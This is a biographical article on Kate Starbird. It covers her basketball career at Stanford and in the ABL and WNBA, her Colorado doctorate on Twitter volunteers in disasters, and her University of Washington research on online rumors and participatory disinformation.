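# Kate Starbird: from Stanford and professional basketball to research on online rumors at the University of Washington

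## Basketball at Stanford and in the professional leagues, 1993 to 2006

Kate Starbird (born 1975) is an American computer scientist and former professional basketball player. She is a professor in the Department of Human Centered Design and Engineering (HCDE) at the University of Washington, where she co-founded the Center for an Informed Public, a misinformation research center, in 2019. Her field is crisis informatics, the study of how people use information technology, especially social media, during disasters and other disruptive events. Much of her work concerns rumors, meaning unverified claims that spread while people are uncertain about what has happened. A rumor may turn out to be true. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is the content of a deliberate effort to mislead, and the people who spread it often believe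 it. In February 2026, the university's athletics department honored Starbird at a women's basketball game. The announcement, *Dr. Kate Starbird Honored by UW Athletics*, listed her research prizes and a scoring record she had set at Stanford almost three decades earlier.

### Stanford

Starbird grew up in Tacoma, Washington. From age 14 to 18 she played in the gyms of Fort Lewis, a nearby Army post. She later told OL Reign, a Seattle soccer club, that she was often the only woman in the game. The soldiers did not want to guard a girl. "I had to make them guard me. I had to score," she recalled in The Seattle Times' *Hot Stuff* (1997). She shot with a slingshot-like motion because reaching the basket took all her strength, and no coach later tried to change it.

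Tara VanDerveer, who coached Starbird at Stanford, thought that Fort Lewis had made her a different player than a school team would have. School coaches would have put a girl of 6 feet 2 inches with the other tall players. Starbird instead learned to dribble, drive and finish on the run in the open court, before the defense was set. At Lakes High School she scored 2,753 points in 104 games, a Washington state record according to WIAA's *Kate Starbird*, her entry in the hall of fame of the state's school athletics association. VanDerveer saw none of those games in person. She offered Starbird a scholarship based on two videotapes, she told The Seattle Times in *Starbird Nerd At Heart, Star On Court* (1997).

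Starbird played four seasons at Stanford, from 1993 to 1997, and her scoring average rose each year, from 9.9 points a game as a freshman to 16.0 as a sophomore, 20.1 as a junior and 20.9 as a senior. The Los Angeles Times article *Dynasty in the Making* (1995) describes a win over California in her sophomore season in which she scored four points in 28 seconds on two layups, each after a teammate took a rebound and threw it the length of the floor. The next season she scored 44 points against the University of Southern California (USC), her best single game and a school record at the time.

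Starbird's best season was her senior year, when she scored 753 points in 36 games, a record for the Pac-10, Stanford's athletic conference. On February 22, 1997, in a game against USC, she passed Val Whiting's 2,077 career points to become Stanford's leading scorer. Stanford Athletics' *Women's Basketball* (1997) lists her final total as 2,215 points in 131 games, an average of 16.9. The record lasted until January 31, 2008, when Candice Wiggins broke it, also against USC, as Stanford Athletics' *Wiggins Reigns Supreme and Cardinal Romp* describes.

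Stanford reached the Final Four, the semifinal round of the national college tournament, in 1995, 1996 and 1997, but did not win the title in any of those years. The 1997 team had the best record of the three, with 34 wins and two losses. Both losses were to Old Dominion, the second by 83 to 82 in the national semifinal.

Starbird won most of the national player of the year awards for 1997, including the Naismith Award and those given by the coaches' association, the basketball writers' association and *The Sporting News*. The Associated Press chose Kara Wolters of Connecticut, though later profiles often read as if Starbird had won every award.

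She also earned a degree in computer science, with a grade average of 3.3. At the 1997 Final Four, a Seattle Times reporter found her as proud of a computer pinball game she had written as of anything she had done on court, and noted that she owned a T-shirt reading "I'm a Nerd." She said in a later Stanford Athletics media guide that, of everything basketball had given her, she valued her education "most, by far," and the degree did turn out to matter more than the sport.

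### Two leagues and one contract

Starbird told Pierce College (2014), the community college where she had taken courses while in high school, that she had not thought of basketball as a possible career until her final year at Stanford. The reason was that the United States had no professional women's league in 1995. University of Washington Magazine's *Rhonda Smith, ’95, lives her dream of playing pro basketball in Seattle* describes how Smith, the University of Washington's leading scorer, spent Christmas Day that year at practice in Taiwan because she would otherwise have had to stop playing.

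Then two women's professional leagues opened within a year of each other. The American Basketball League (ABL), an independent venture, began play in the autumn of 1996 and ran its season through the winter, as college basketball does. The Women's National Basketball Association (WNBA), created by the men's league, the NBA, began play in the summer of 1997, during the NBA's off-season. Separate backers and seasons allowed both leagues to operate at first, but they competed for players. The college seniors of 1997 were the first class to graduate with both leagues recruiting.

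The Los Angeles Times' *Starbird Signing to Give ABL Another Victory* called the competition to sign Starbird a bidding war. In *Starbird Put Abl On High Road*, Newnham quoted ABL president Gary Cavalli describing her as "the one player both leagues had to have," and reported that the ABL had signed eight of the ten players both leagues wanted. Starbird signed with the Seattle Reign for three years, at a reported $150,000 for the first season according to The Spokesman-Review's *Starbird Will Get $150,000 In First Season*. The league, not the team, put up the money. The Reign then used its regional pick in the May draft, fourth overall, to formalize the deal. Endorsements raised the package above $250,000 a year, which The Seattle Times thought was the most in women's basketball. Starbird was uneasy about earning more than the league's two best players, saying, "I simply haven't paid my dues."

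Starbird chose the ABL mostly because of Seattle, which was close to home and a center of the computer industry. The league also offered more games than the WNBA, a standard of play that the newspaper rated higher, and pay that was at least as good. In her later interview with OL Reign, she mentioned only the chance to return to Seattle, which she called part of the reason.

The Reign had won 17 games and lost 23 in its first season, when its Olympic center, Venus Lacy, had knee surgery and then a serious car accident, according to Fun While It Lasted's *Seattle Reign American Basketball League*. On the eve of Starbird's debut in October 1997, VanDerveer predicted that people would say "Kate wow!" if Seattle played fast, but might say "Kate who?" if the team walked the ball up the floor. VanDerveer also worried that Starbird, who weighed 150 pounds, would not be able to show her best qualities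 if referees let defenders lean on her and turn games into wrestling matches.

Starbird's first professional season was middling. She started all 44 games and averaged 12.7 points in about 34 minutes, going by the totals in Stats Crew's *Kate Starbird*. Her team changed coaches after a 6–15 start, finished 15–29 and fifth in its conference, and drew an average crowd of 3,321, according to Stats Crew's *1997-98 Seattle Reign Roster*. She was third on the team in scoring. "It's a big step up," she said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Kate Starbird Goes From College Heights To Pro Hoops 101*. Her off-season plans included working on her jump shot and "putting on about 20 pounds."

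Starbird was averaging between 13 and 14 points a game in her second season, slightly more than in her first, when the ABL shut down and filed for bankruptcy in late December 1998. She was halfway through her three-year contract. In 59 games for the Reign, she averaged 12.9 points, 2.8 rebounds and 2.8 assists.

### The WNBA

The ABL's collapse left the WNBA as the country's only women's professional league and made all the ABL's players available at once. The WNBA took them in mainly through its 1999 draft, so college seniors that spring had to compete for places with professionals several years older. Both leagues had considered it essential to sign Starbird two years earlier, but she was now a third-round choice, taken by Sacramento with the 26th pick. According to Basketball Reference, the two players picked immediately before her and the one immediately after also came from ABL teams.

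She never again played regularly for an American team. The table shows her one full ABL season alongside her time in the WNBA.

| Season | Team | Games | Starts | Minutes a game | Points a game | Shots made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Seattle Reign (ABL) | 44 | 44 | 34 | 12.7 | 43.3% |
| 1999 | Sacramento Monarchs | 24 | 1 | 9 | 2.0 | 21.8% |
| 2000 | Utah Starzz | 29 | 0 | 12 | 4.0 | 35.8% |
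| 2001 | Utah Starzz | 23 | 7 | 14 | 4.7 | 37.3% |
| 2002 | Utah Starzz | 15 | 0 | 6 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| 2002 | Seattle Storm | 9 | 0 | 21 | 5.9 | 45.5% |
| 2004 | Indiana Fever | 12 | 0 | 10 | 1.7 | 26.1% |
| WNBA total | | 112 | 8 | 11 | 3.3 | 35.0% |

In December 1999 the Miami Sol selected Starbird in an expansion draft, which lets a new team take players from existing ones. The Sol traded her to Utah before she had played a game for them. Utah traded her to the Seattle Storm during the 2002 season. The Storm released her before the 2003 season, and she did not play that summer. She played one last summer, with Indiana, in 2004.

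Starbird's scoring average fell from 12.7 points in the ABL to 3.3 in the WNBA, mostly because she played less. Her minutes fell by two thirds, while her scoring rate fell by about a fifth, from 15 points per 40 minutes to 12. In her nine games for the Storm, she had the highest average of her WNBA career because she played 21 minutes a game, scoring at roughly her usual rate. Her shooting may have contributed to her loss of playing time, since coaches tend to give minutes to players who make their shots, and in Sacramento she made barely one in five.

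It is harder to establish why her shooting declined, but the best-supported explanation is physical. VanDerveer had raised it before Starbird played a professional game. In November 1998, a few weeks before the ABL folded, Starbird told The Seattle Times (*Standing Tall Through It All*, 1998) that everybody was "bigger and stronger at this level," and described herself as too skinny but still able to play. She does not seem to have gained the 20 pounds, as the WNBA's *Kate Starbird* lists her at 153. Her shooting percentages also point this way. Her free throws, which nobody guards, slipped only from 81.5 percent at Stanford to 80.5 percent in the WNBA, while her three-point shooting, which defenders do contest, fell from 39.2 percent to 24.4.

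That evidence is only suggestive. VanDerveer was making a prediction, and Starbird's remarks about strength concern the ABL, where she had coped well enough to start every game of a season. A reserve who comes off the bench for ten minutes may also shoot worse than a starter, whatever her build. A good ABL record also did not determine how a player would do in the WNBA. Adrienne Goodson, whom Utah took one pick after Starbird, averaged 12.2 points over 221 WNBA games, while the two former ABL players picked just ahead of Starbird averaged 3.2 each, almost the same as Starbird. Years later, Starbird told Pierce College, without offering a cause or an excuse, that she had done less well as a professional than in college, and that she thought "that kind of struggle is good for people."

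### Europe, and the end

Because the WNBA plays in summer, Starbird was able to spend five winters playing in Europe. Published accounts differ on the first two. Some put her in France in 2000–01 and in Austria the year after, while others put her in France in 2001–02. Records from FIBA, the international federation, place her in Austria in 2000–01. FIBA's *Catharine Evelyn Starbird* lists three games for the club Gustino in the 2001 Ronchetti Cup, a second-tier European competition, with an average of 4 points. An earlier FIBA match record shows that Gustino played its home games in Wels, Austria, and FIBA's *Ronchetti Cup 2001* dates the competition from September 27, 2000, to April 18, 2001. Her season with the French club Saint-Jacques Sport Reims therefore belongs to 2001–02.

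In the winter of 2003–04, after the Storm had let her go, Starbird played 14 games for Adecco Estudiantes in Madrid and averaged 18.7 points and 5.1 rebounds, close to her figures as a Stanford senior. When she returned to the WNBA the next summer, with Indiana, she averaged 1.7 points. Fourteen games in Spain against different opposition cannot show that WNBA coaches had misjudged her, but they make it hard to believe that she had simply lost the ability to score against professionals.

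She returned to Madrid after the Indiana season and played her last season, 2005–06, with PDV Ibiza. *Kate Starbird chooses a different route* (Evans, 2013) reports that photographs from the island were the only basketball souvenirs in her university office when a Seattle Times reporter visited. Starbird was 30 and had never held a job outside sport. She told Pierce College that she hadn't slept in the same bed for more than six months at a time in years. She gave another reason for stopping: "I was a very good player, but I wasn't getting any better." She was already thinking about going back to school when, according to UW CSE's *On mentoring* (2012), an unexpected email from a computer scientist at the University of Washington gave her a way back into the field.

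## The doctorate at Colorado: how volunteers used Twitter in disasters, up to 2012

The email came from David Notkin, who knew that Starbird had studied computer science at Stanford and had "sort of kept a vague eye on her." He invited her to a leadership meeting of the National Center for Women & Information Technology. UW CSE reported that she sat beside the head of the University of Colorado's technology program at the meeting, and that he invited her to apply. This was evidently Bobby Schnabel, then director of the ATLAS Institute in Boulder, which offered a doctorate in Technology, Media and Society. In the acknowledgments of her 2012 dissertation, *Crowdwork, Crisis and Convergence*, Starbird thanked Schnabel for an "oh-so-slight intervention" six years earlier.

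That dates the invitation to about 2006, the year she stopped playing. Schnabel eventually persuaded her to enroll, but had left Colorado before her first class. By 2009 she was a doctoral student studying how people helped each other online after disasters, according to *10 of Seattle's Most Influential Thinkers* (Cassidy and Grossman, 2021). She therefore enrolled between 2006 and 2009, probably in 2007 or 2008.

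Early in her studies she met Leysia Palen, a computer scientist at Boulder who became her adviser. Starbird later wrote that there was "not a chance" she would have ended up in crisis informatics otherwise. Palen's research group, Project EPIC (Empowering the Public with Information in Crisis), built on an old observation from sociology that disasters draw messages as well as people who want to help. In the 1950s, letters, telegrams and phone calls swamped the local mail and telephone systems. Palen's group studied what happened when the messages moved online. After the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech, for example, its researchers followed strangers on Facebook as they worked together to find out the victims' names.

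In the spring of 2009 the group, which now included Starbird, collected tweets about floods on the Red River and grassfires in Oklahoma. Among the relevant tweets from local people, 61 percent of those about the floods and 76 percent of those about the fires contained information that could help someone understand what was happening. But useful reports were hard to find, because most of the people tweeting about the floods lived somewhere else and about 90 percent of the flood tweets contained information already available online. The National Science Foundation supported the work through grants to Palen and a graduate research fellowship, which Starbird held by May 2010.

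### Tweak the Tweet

Software was not much help in finding useful tweets. A program trained to recognize them in a flood did badly with an earthquake, and a search for "cyclone" could return thousands of messages about Iowa State's football team, the Cyclones. Starbird wondered whether people could do part of the job by writing tweets in a form that a simple program could read. On November 14, 2009, at a hackathon called Random Hacks of Kindness, she and Jeannie Stamberger, of Carnegie Mellon's disaster management program in Silicon Valley, worked out a way. They published the proposal in *Tweak the Tweet* in May 2010.

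They built on the hashtags, keywords starting with #, that many Twitter users already added to their messages so that others could find them. This habit had become more common during the California wildfires of 2007. Adding a few more hashtags would be easier for a frightened person than using a new app. Starbird and Stamberger wanted emergency agencies and local media to broadcast sample tweets repeatedly so that people at the scene could copy the format. In their invented example, Joe is fleeing a fire in a town called Lakewood when a friend forwards him the Red Cross's samples. Within minutes, he is using the new format to report the fire's position and a closed road.

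The version Starbird later used had a tag for the event, one for the type of report (such as #need, #damage or #shelter), and #loc before the location. Other tags could mark a contact, a time or a source.

A real plea from the 2010 Haiti earthquake shows how it worked. Starbird and Palen printed it with the name and phone number changed. The original tweet said that Marie Girard, at the French Institute on Ruelle Robin in Port-au-Prince, needed food and water for children, toddlers and a pregnant woman, and it gave a number to call. A volunteer rewrote the message with tags:

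| Tag | Text after the tag | What a program can record |
|---|---|---|
| #haiti | none | The event |
| #needs | food H20 | The type of report and the supplies |
| #name | Marie Girard | The person asking for help |
| #loc | Institut Franse, Ruelle Robin P-a-P | The place |
| #info | 5555-5555 | Further details, here a phone number |
| #source | @Delmon | The account that posted the original |

A person can understand either version, but a program has trouble with the original because nothing marks where the name stops and the address starts. In the tagged version, it can find #loc, copy everything up to the next #, and store that as the location. After doing the same for every tagged tweet, it can list all the requests for food, throw out near-duplicates and put the rest on a map. Starbird eventually wrote software that did this and posted the results in public spreadsheets and maps. The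 software could also fill in some missing details. If a tweet about flooding in Vermont gave only a street address, it tried that address with "Vermont" added, and then with "Burlington, Vermont."

Tweets were limited to 140 characters and the tags used some of them, so rewriting a tweet could mean leaving out information. In this case the volunteer left out the children and the pregnant woman, details a relief worker would have wanted when deciding whom to help first. The volunteer also put the phone number after #info instead of #contact, the tag meant for it.

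### The Haiti volunteers

The earthquake struck Haiti on January 12, 2010, and killed between 200,000 and 250,000 people. Two days later, after some argument, Palen's group launched Tweak the Tweet. They had never tested it on users and had no software ready to process the tweets. Few Haitians used Twitter, so the project might favor the needs of those who did. It would also interfere with the behavior the group studied. They decided that helping even one person would be worth it. For ten days they sent out automated instructions in English and French, and most of the group also rewrote real requests in the format as examples.

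Starbird and Palen examined the results in *Voluntweeters* (2011). They identified every account that had posted a tweet containing #haiti and at least one of the special tags during those ten days. They then collected the accounts' public tweets from January 10 to February 1, as far back as Twitter allowed. This gave them 292,928 tweets from 339 accounts, six of which belonged to their own team.

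Hardly anyone in Haiti used the format. Ten people used it for their own needs or offers, and only four of them were in Haiti. Another 74 people, whom Starbird and Palen called translators, rewrote information from elsewhere in the format. Users outside the research team sent 2,911 tweets in the format: 1,040 translations, 39 originals, 1,732 retweets (forwarded copies) and 100 that the researchers could not classify. The idea spread less unaided than even these figures suggest, because the researchers sent 38.5 percent of the tweets in the dissertation's count, which included their own.

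Use by outsiders also fell when the researchers stopped posting examples. The team posted 141 rewritten requests on January 21, 54 the next day and almost none after that. Over the same days, outsiders' tweets in the format fell from more than 120 a day to fewer than 50, even though the automated instructions continued until January 24. Starbird concluded that people picked up the format more by seeing it in use than by reading instructions. The timing supports her conclusion, but the emergency was also changing by then, which could have left fewer requests to rewrite.

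The researchers tried to contact all 74 translators that summer. Of these, 37 replied and 19 completed an interview by email. (One chapter of the dissertation gives 20 interviews, including one by phone.) Seventeen of the 19 were women, and the group's average age was 40. Fifteen were in the United States or Canada, and none was in Haiti.

Rewriting tweets was a small part of the work for many of the volunteers. One, who tweeted as MelyMello, began by adding minutes to Haitians' cell phones and collected donations through PayPal to pay for more. Within three days she was asking a contact who had people in Haiti to help 1,500 people without food or water. Another volunteer passed on a request for a truck, and about half an hour later a woman with contacts on the ground replied that one had been arranged. Others called the phone numbers in tweets to check whether requests were still current,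 or copied reports between Twitter and Ushahidi, a website that mapped reports from the public. Some tweeted for 16 hours a day.

Most of the translators had never been in touch before the earthquake, yet each had public exchanges with 7.7 others on average. The core of the network stayed intact when Starbird and Palen removed their own team from it, so their recruiting had not created the group. To explain how it formed, they used a theory by the sociologists Kreps and Bosworth that new groups in disasters develop four things, in varying order: resources, joint activities, a division of labor and a shared reason for existing. Groups that started with resources had been fairly rare. The Haiti volunteers started with Twitter and its hashtags, found each other through them, began working together and only then divided up the work. Some later joined Humanity Road, a volunteer organization that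 took formal shape during the Haiti response.

It is unclear how much the volunteers helped. The tweets show that someone had arranged a truck, but not that it arrived. "I'll never know if my tweets actually helped," one volunteer said. The interviews probably missed some of the people who had the worst time. Several accounts had gone silent or disappeared by the summer, and Starbird and Palen suspected that some of their owners had quit from exhaustion. One woman who replied still had nightmares about the cries for help. Other volunteers were angry with the large aid organizations, which they felt had shut them out once the official response was in place.

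### Crowdwork

The aid organizations also complained that social media and the volunteers on it had added to a mass of information they already could not handle. In her dissertation, partly a response to this complaint, Starbird argued that the online crowd producing so many messages could also help sort them. She called this activity "crowdwork." The usual word was "crowdsourcing," but people used that for everything from Wikipedia to tiny paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Starbird thought it hid what volunteers actually did, particularly how they found their own tasks and organized themselves.

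She described crowdwork as a filter with several layers. Some people post what they know, and others forward it or direct it to someone who can act on it. Others put it into a standard form, as the translators did, and still others combine many reports into a map or a list. Software could help at each layer and learn from people's choices.

Two of the four studies in Starbird's dissertation were about Tweak the Tweet and the Haiti volunteers. For a third, she volunteered with Humanity Road for more than 14 months. The fourth was about the 2011 uprising in Egypt, and in it she tested, among other things, whether retweet patterns could help identify which Twitter users were actually in Cairo.

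Starbird based this work on distributed cognition, the idea that thinking takes place between people and their tools as well as inside individual heads. Edwin Hutchins, whose work she drew on heavily, was on her dissertation committee. Her clearest example is Humanity Road's response to an earthquake in Peru in October 2011. Volunteers were using a Skype chat both to share what they found and to coordinate, and soon they could not tell who was doing what. Then one of the leaders opened a shared Google document. Volunteers could see from its blank sections what was missing, and they began to mark the parts they were working on, so nobody had to keep the whole operation in mind. After leaving Colorado, Starbird took this approach further in *Delivering Patients to Sacré Coeur* (2013).

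Starbird acknowledged that Tweak the Tweet never caught on widely with the people affected by disasters, though she had run it in some 20 of them. Its most promising use came after the tornado in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, when volunteers led the effort themselves. One man from a nearby city used it to ask for fans to cool overheated animals at the local shelter. Even there, the busiest account sent only 78 tweets in the format. Starbird asked whether it might be better for volunteers to enter reports directly into Ushahidi. Her best argument for the format was that everyone on Twitter could see it in use, which might draw in more helpers. She also left open whether crowds like these would ever gather for slower problems, such as poverty or climate change.

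False information takes up little of the dissertation, which runs to more than 330 pages before the bibliography. Starbird listed it among the problems of social media data and cited research showing that, after the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Twitter users were far more likely to challenge false tweets than true ones. She also traced one rumor in detail.

On January 26, 2010, a man in Haiti tweeted that he had heard of child trafficking at a hospital and asked UNICEF to look into it. An acquaintance repeated this as an urgent report and later said an eyewitness had confirmed it. Volunteers sent it to the US Navy and Army, found the hospital's coordinates and added them to the warning. One user garbled the story and accused a nurse of the trafficking, when the nurse was supposedly the source. Others corrected the user, and she and a few more began to question the whole report. The next day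 the man who had started it looked into the case and announced that it was a rumor.

Starbird presented this as collective intelligence, and the volunteers found the truth within a day. But they had forwarded, mapped and formatted a false report as skillfully as they did real ones, and by her own count the retraction spread less widely than the accusation. Hours after the retraction, another volunteer reposted the accusation in the Tweak the Tweet format, using coordinates that others had already replaced with better ones.

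In June 2026, Starbird told News Over Noise's *Crowdsourcing Reality* that her dissertation was about "all of the pro-social things people do during crisis events," and that rumors became a bigger part of what she saw around 2012 and 2013, when her group was looking at data from the Boston Marathon bombing. The hospital rumor shows that rumors were already present in her Haiti data, though in 2012 she still treated them mainly as a problem volunteers could handle. She was scheduled to speak at the University of Washington in March 2012, according to a UW CSE announcement, first in HCDE, the department she joined later that year, and the next day in Notkin's department.

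## Research at the University of Washington: from rumors to participatory disinformation, 2012 to 2026

Starbird joined HCDE as an assistant professor in 2012. She was an associate professor by 2023 and a full professor by autumn 2024. She also directs the Emerging Capacities of Mass Participation Laboratory.

Starbird received her main honors between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, SIGCHI, the human-computer interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave her its Societal Impact Award. She also won the University Faculty Lecture Award that year and gave the lecture on February 24, 2025. President Biden gave her the Presidential Early Career Award in January 2025, when she was already a full professor. Pistorius (2025), in *HCDE Professor Kate Starbird awarded Presidential Early Career Award*, called it the government's highest honor for early-career scientists and engineers.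 In January 2026, ACM announced that she was a Fellow in its 2025 class.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. Starbird's group expected Twitter users to correct each other's mistakes. The Haiti volunteers had exposed the hospital rumor within a day, and researchers studying Chile's 2010 earthquake had found roughly one correction for every false tweet. In her 2025 faculty lecture, *A Spotlight on Rumors*, Starbird recalled that the team had set out to prove that a "self-correcting crowd" existed.

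For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts over six days, starting less than three hours after the explosions. They mapped the 100 most common hashtags to see what people were discussing and chose three rumors that had proved false. They then used keywords to find tweets about each rumor and sorted them into misinformation, corrections and everything else.

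| Rumor | False tweets | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US agents or military contractors planted the bombs | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| A missing student, Sunil Tripathi, was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The first rumor began with a true NBC News report that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later, a Twitter user assumed that the child was a girl who had been running. Within minutes, someone else added a photograph of a girl in a different race, which the researchers judged to be a deliberate fake.

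Users did better at correcting the rumor about Tripathi. Some had thought he resembled a suspect in the FBI's photographs, but he had died weeks before the bombing. False tweets about him jumped from 40 in ten minutes to 4,690 after posts claimed that the police had named him. Corrections were starting to outnumber the accusations before the FBI identified the real suspects, and the corrections continued long afterward.

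Corrections of the government-plot rumor seemed to come from outsiders who criticized the speculation without talking to those who believed it. The rumor returned even after the police caught the surviving bomber.

These ratios are approximate. Twitter limited the collection to 50 tweets a second at busy times, and a search for "girl" and "running" would miss a correction that left out either word. The researchers also chose only false rumors, so they could not say how often the crowd gets things right. Still, a few missed corrections could not explain a ratio of 44 to 1. The group had hoped to build software that would find false rumors by looking for corrections, and the ratio made that approach less promising. Maddock, Starbird and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures*, looked for other signs, such as how a rumor's volume changed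 over time and how many different websites people linked to.

### Conspiracy theories and Russian accounts

Starbird nearly left the government-plot rumor out of the 2014 paper. She said in the lecture that she did not want to spend the rest of her life talking about conspiracy theories, and at first she steered her students away from them. But the conspiracy tweets linked to a wide range of websites, many of which the researchers had never heard of, while links in tweets about the other rumors usually led to articles debunking the claim.

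Similar theories followed later attacks and seemed to take up more of the conversation each time. In 2016 the group mapped the websites that people cited when they claimed that mass shootings were staged or had secret perpetrators, then spent months reading them. Some sites existed to attract clicks, while others were partisan news outlets or carried Iranian and Russian state propaganda. A site with one conspiracy theory often had several, on subjects from vaccines to UFOs. Starbird came to think that regular readers might learn to see any event as the result of a plot. She could not tell from the sites whether that happened, but reading them persuaded her that the theories were not all honest mistakes.

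Starbird discovered Russian accounts in her team's data by accident. Some of her students were studying arguments about police shootings in 2016 among people who used the hashtags #BlackLivesMatter and #BlueLivesMatter. Their map of retweets showed two groups, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, that rarely agreed on what a shooting meant. The team published the study in October 2017. A few weeks later, Starbird read a list of accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization in St. Petersburg that ran covert influence campaigns, and recognized some of the names from the tables in her paper.

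The Russian accounts had been active on both sides of the conversation, and a few were among the most influential in it. Twitter's chief executive had retweeted one of the accounts on the left. Others had infiltrated conservative activism, where prominent Americans repeatedly shared their posts. Most of the people who helped the campaign were Americans who didn't know they were helping it.

In 1985 Ladislav Bittman, who had once worked in disinformation, called people who unknowingly help a campaign "unwitting agents". Starbird, Arif and Wilson developed the idea in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019), which described online disinformation as a collaboration between people who know about a campaign and crowds who do not. Starbird told News Over Noise that this was the group's first paper to treat the process as both top-down and bottom-up. The crowds forwarded what they were given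 and also made their own material.

### How the Sharpie rumor spread

In the 2020 presidential election, Starbird saw disinformation that did not need a foreign agency. She calls it participatory disinformation because political leaders, influencers and ordinary users make it together, and many of them sincerely believe it. Her main example is a claim that Sharpie pens had spoiled ballots in Arizona. Her team followed the claim as part of the Election Integrity Partnership, a research collaboration that tracked rumors about voting.

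In June 2020 President Trump tweeted that the election would be rigged, and he and his allies repeated the charge for months. His campaign also asked supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and collect evidence of fraud. Starbird calls this expectation of fraud a frame, the assumption or storyline through which people interpret evidence.

On Election Day, voters supplied the evidence when some noticed that the Sharpies at their polling places bled through the paper. Officials had recommended the pens because the ink dried quickly, and the bleed-through did not stop votes from being counted. The first complaint in the team's data, from a voter in Chicago, got no response, and the first from Arizona got 19 retweets. Most early posts sounded worried, and many advised people to bring their own pens.

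After Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden that night, people began to post accusations that Democrats had handed out Sharpies on purpose, and influencers picked out the voters' stories that fit the charge. An Arizona woman's angry post sharing a video about the pens received 8,941 retweets. The next morning Matt Schlapp, a conservative political operative, told his followers that the pens were apparently invalidating ballots in Republican precincts. Soon afterward the rumor drew more than 80,000 tweets in an hour and a half, more than in the previous 24 hours. Two of Trump's sons helped spread it.

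The response shaped what people did next, because influencers could see which claims brought them attention and voters could see which stories influencers would share. A week after the election, a blogger with 86,000 followers said that someone had stolen her mother's vote, and urged people to check for votes cast under their former names. She shared the replies that seemed to support her, and organizers of the "Stop the Steal" movement joined in. She gained nearly 30,000 followers in 13 hours before Twitter suspended her account. No evidence emerged for her central claim.

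Some rumors depended less on ordinary users. In September 2020 a story spread with photographs said to show ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma, California. The photographs actually showed old envelopes from the 2018 election. Three quarters of the tweets about the story repeated one partisan journalist's post or linked to one partisan website. That looks more like the account of Yochai Benkler and colleagues, who had argued in 2020 that politicians and the mass media drove false claims about mail-in voting. Even so, someone outside the media had sent in the photographs. By contrast, five tweets accounted for half of the Sharpie rumor's overnight growth, and three of those came from people with few followers.

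The evidence is strong on who posted what and in which order, but weaker on how typical the cases are. The team picked three from hundreds, all of them on Twitter, and missed about 30 percent of the Sharpie tweets on Election Day because of Twitter's collection limits. The evidence also cannot show how voters would have interpreted the pens if Trump had never mentioned fraud.

### Evidence and frames

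Checking the voters' photographs would not have exposed the rumor, because the ink really had bled through. In *Misinformation is more than just bad facts*, an article written shortly before the 2024 election, Starbird and Prochaska argued that most misleading election rumors similarly begin with people misunderstanding real evidence.

They explained this through collective sensemaking, the process by which a group works out an explanation for an uncertain event. People choose a frame that fits the evidence, and the frame then affects which evidence they notice. A false rumor can therefore come from a bad fact or a bad frame. A disinformation campaign can plant false evidence or teach people to expect fraud. This helps explain why Arizona officials had so little success when they said on Election Day that the pens were safe. They addressed only the concern about ink, and many of the people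 they hoped to reassure already distrusted the election.

If frames work this way, they should outlast the event that produced them. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Starbird co-wrote, compared about 1,000 tweets from ten rumors, half from 2020 and half from 2022. In 2022, vote-counting machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, rejected some ballots, and officials told voters to put those ballots in a box for counting elsewhere. The machines had failed, and the box was part of the normal backup procedure, but many people online took both as further proof of Democratic fraud. The researchers found that in 2022 people no longer had to tell the story of a stolen election, because they could assume their audience knew it.

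Some people that year complained that voters were losing their rights, rather than about fraud, but they blamed the same villains. The researchers therefore proposed that frames come from a "deep story," the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for a broad story about the world that feels true to the people who hold it. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the deep story from the same kind of tweets it was supposed to explain. Interviewing the people who wrote the tweets would be a better test.

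In a 2025 paper, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron counted how people changed each other's frames. According to *What is going on?*, Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper, 17 percent of the comments that people added to others' tweets made the charge more serious, for example by turning a claim that an election was badly run into a claim that it was fraudulent. Another 27 percent argued against the tweet they quoted. So the audience often changed a story as it passed it on, though not always by alleging fraud.

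In October 2026 the group published *New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of what election rumors have in common, with Starbird again a co-author. They started with 590 rumors from 2020 and 2022, kept 568, and found that most combined an actor, an object and an action, such as election officials hiding suitcases of ballots. One rumor in Detroit grew from a video of a man unloading a newscaster's camera equipment, packed in a black case, from a van in the middle of the night.

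The researchers hope this "grammar" will help people recognize new rumors quickly and anticipate how they will develop, but they have not yet shown that it can predict a rumor. Their method may also have made the pattern look stronger than it is, because they worked mainly from summaries written by a version of ChatGPT that they had instructed to look for actors and their alleged actions.

### Intent and belief

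Disinformation is by definition meant to mislead, and tweets are poor evidence of what the people posting them believe. Starbird told News Over Noise that it is "really hard to disentangle" people who knowingly take part in a campaign from those who have simply joined in. Sometimes there is outside evidence, such as Twitter's identification of the Russian accounts. The Arizona woman whose Sharpie post went viral deleted her tweets on the subject after reading a correction in the local news, which suggests she had been sincere.

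In most cases, it is harder to tell whether people believe the false claims they spread. Starbird's team listed influential accounts that had spread ten or more false claims about the 2020 election. Their persistence doesn't show that they knew the claims were false, because a committed believer would be persistent too. Many influencers wrote that a story was "big if true" or that they were just asking questions. That could be honest caution or a way to spread a claim without taking responsibility for it.

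One solution is to avoid the accusation until there is evidence for it. In *Rumors Have Rules*, Spiro and Starbird (2023) recommended the word "rumor" partly because people can use it without judging whether a claim is true. They warned that calling a claim misinformation when it might be true, as with the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, damages public trust. Starbird has also begun to prefer "propaganda" for campaigns that do not fit the definition of disinformation, and "bullshit", which she considers Trump very good at, for claims made by people who do not care whether they are true.

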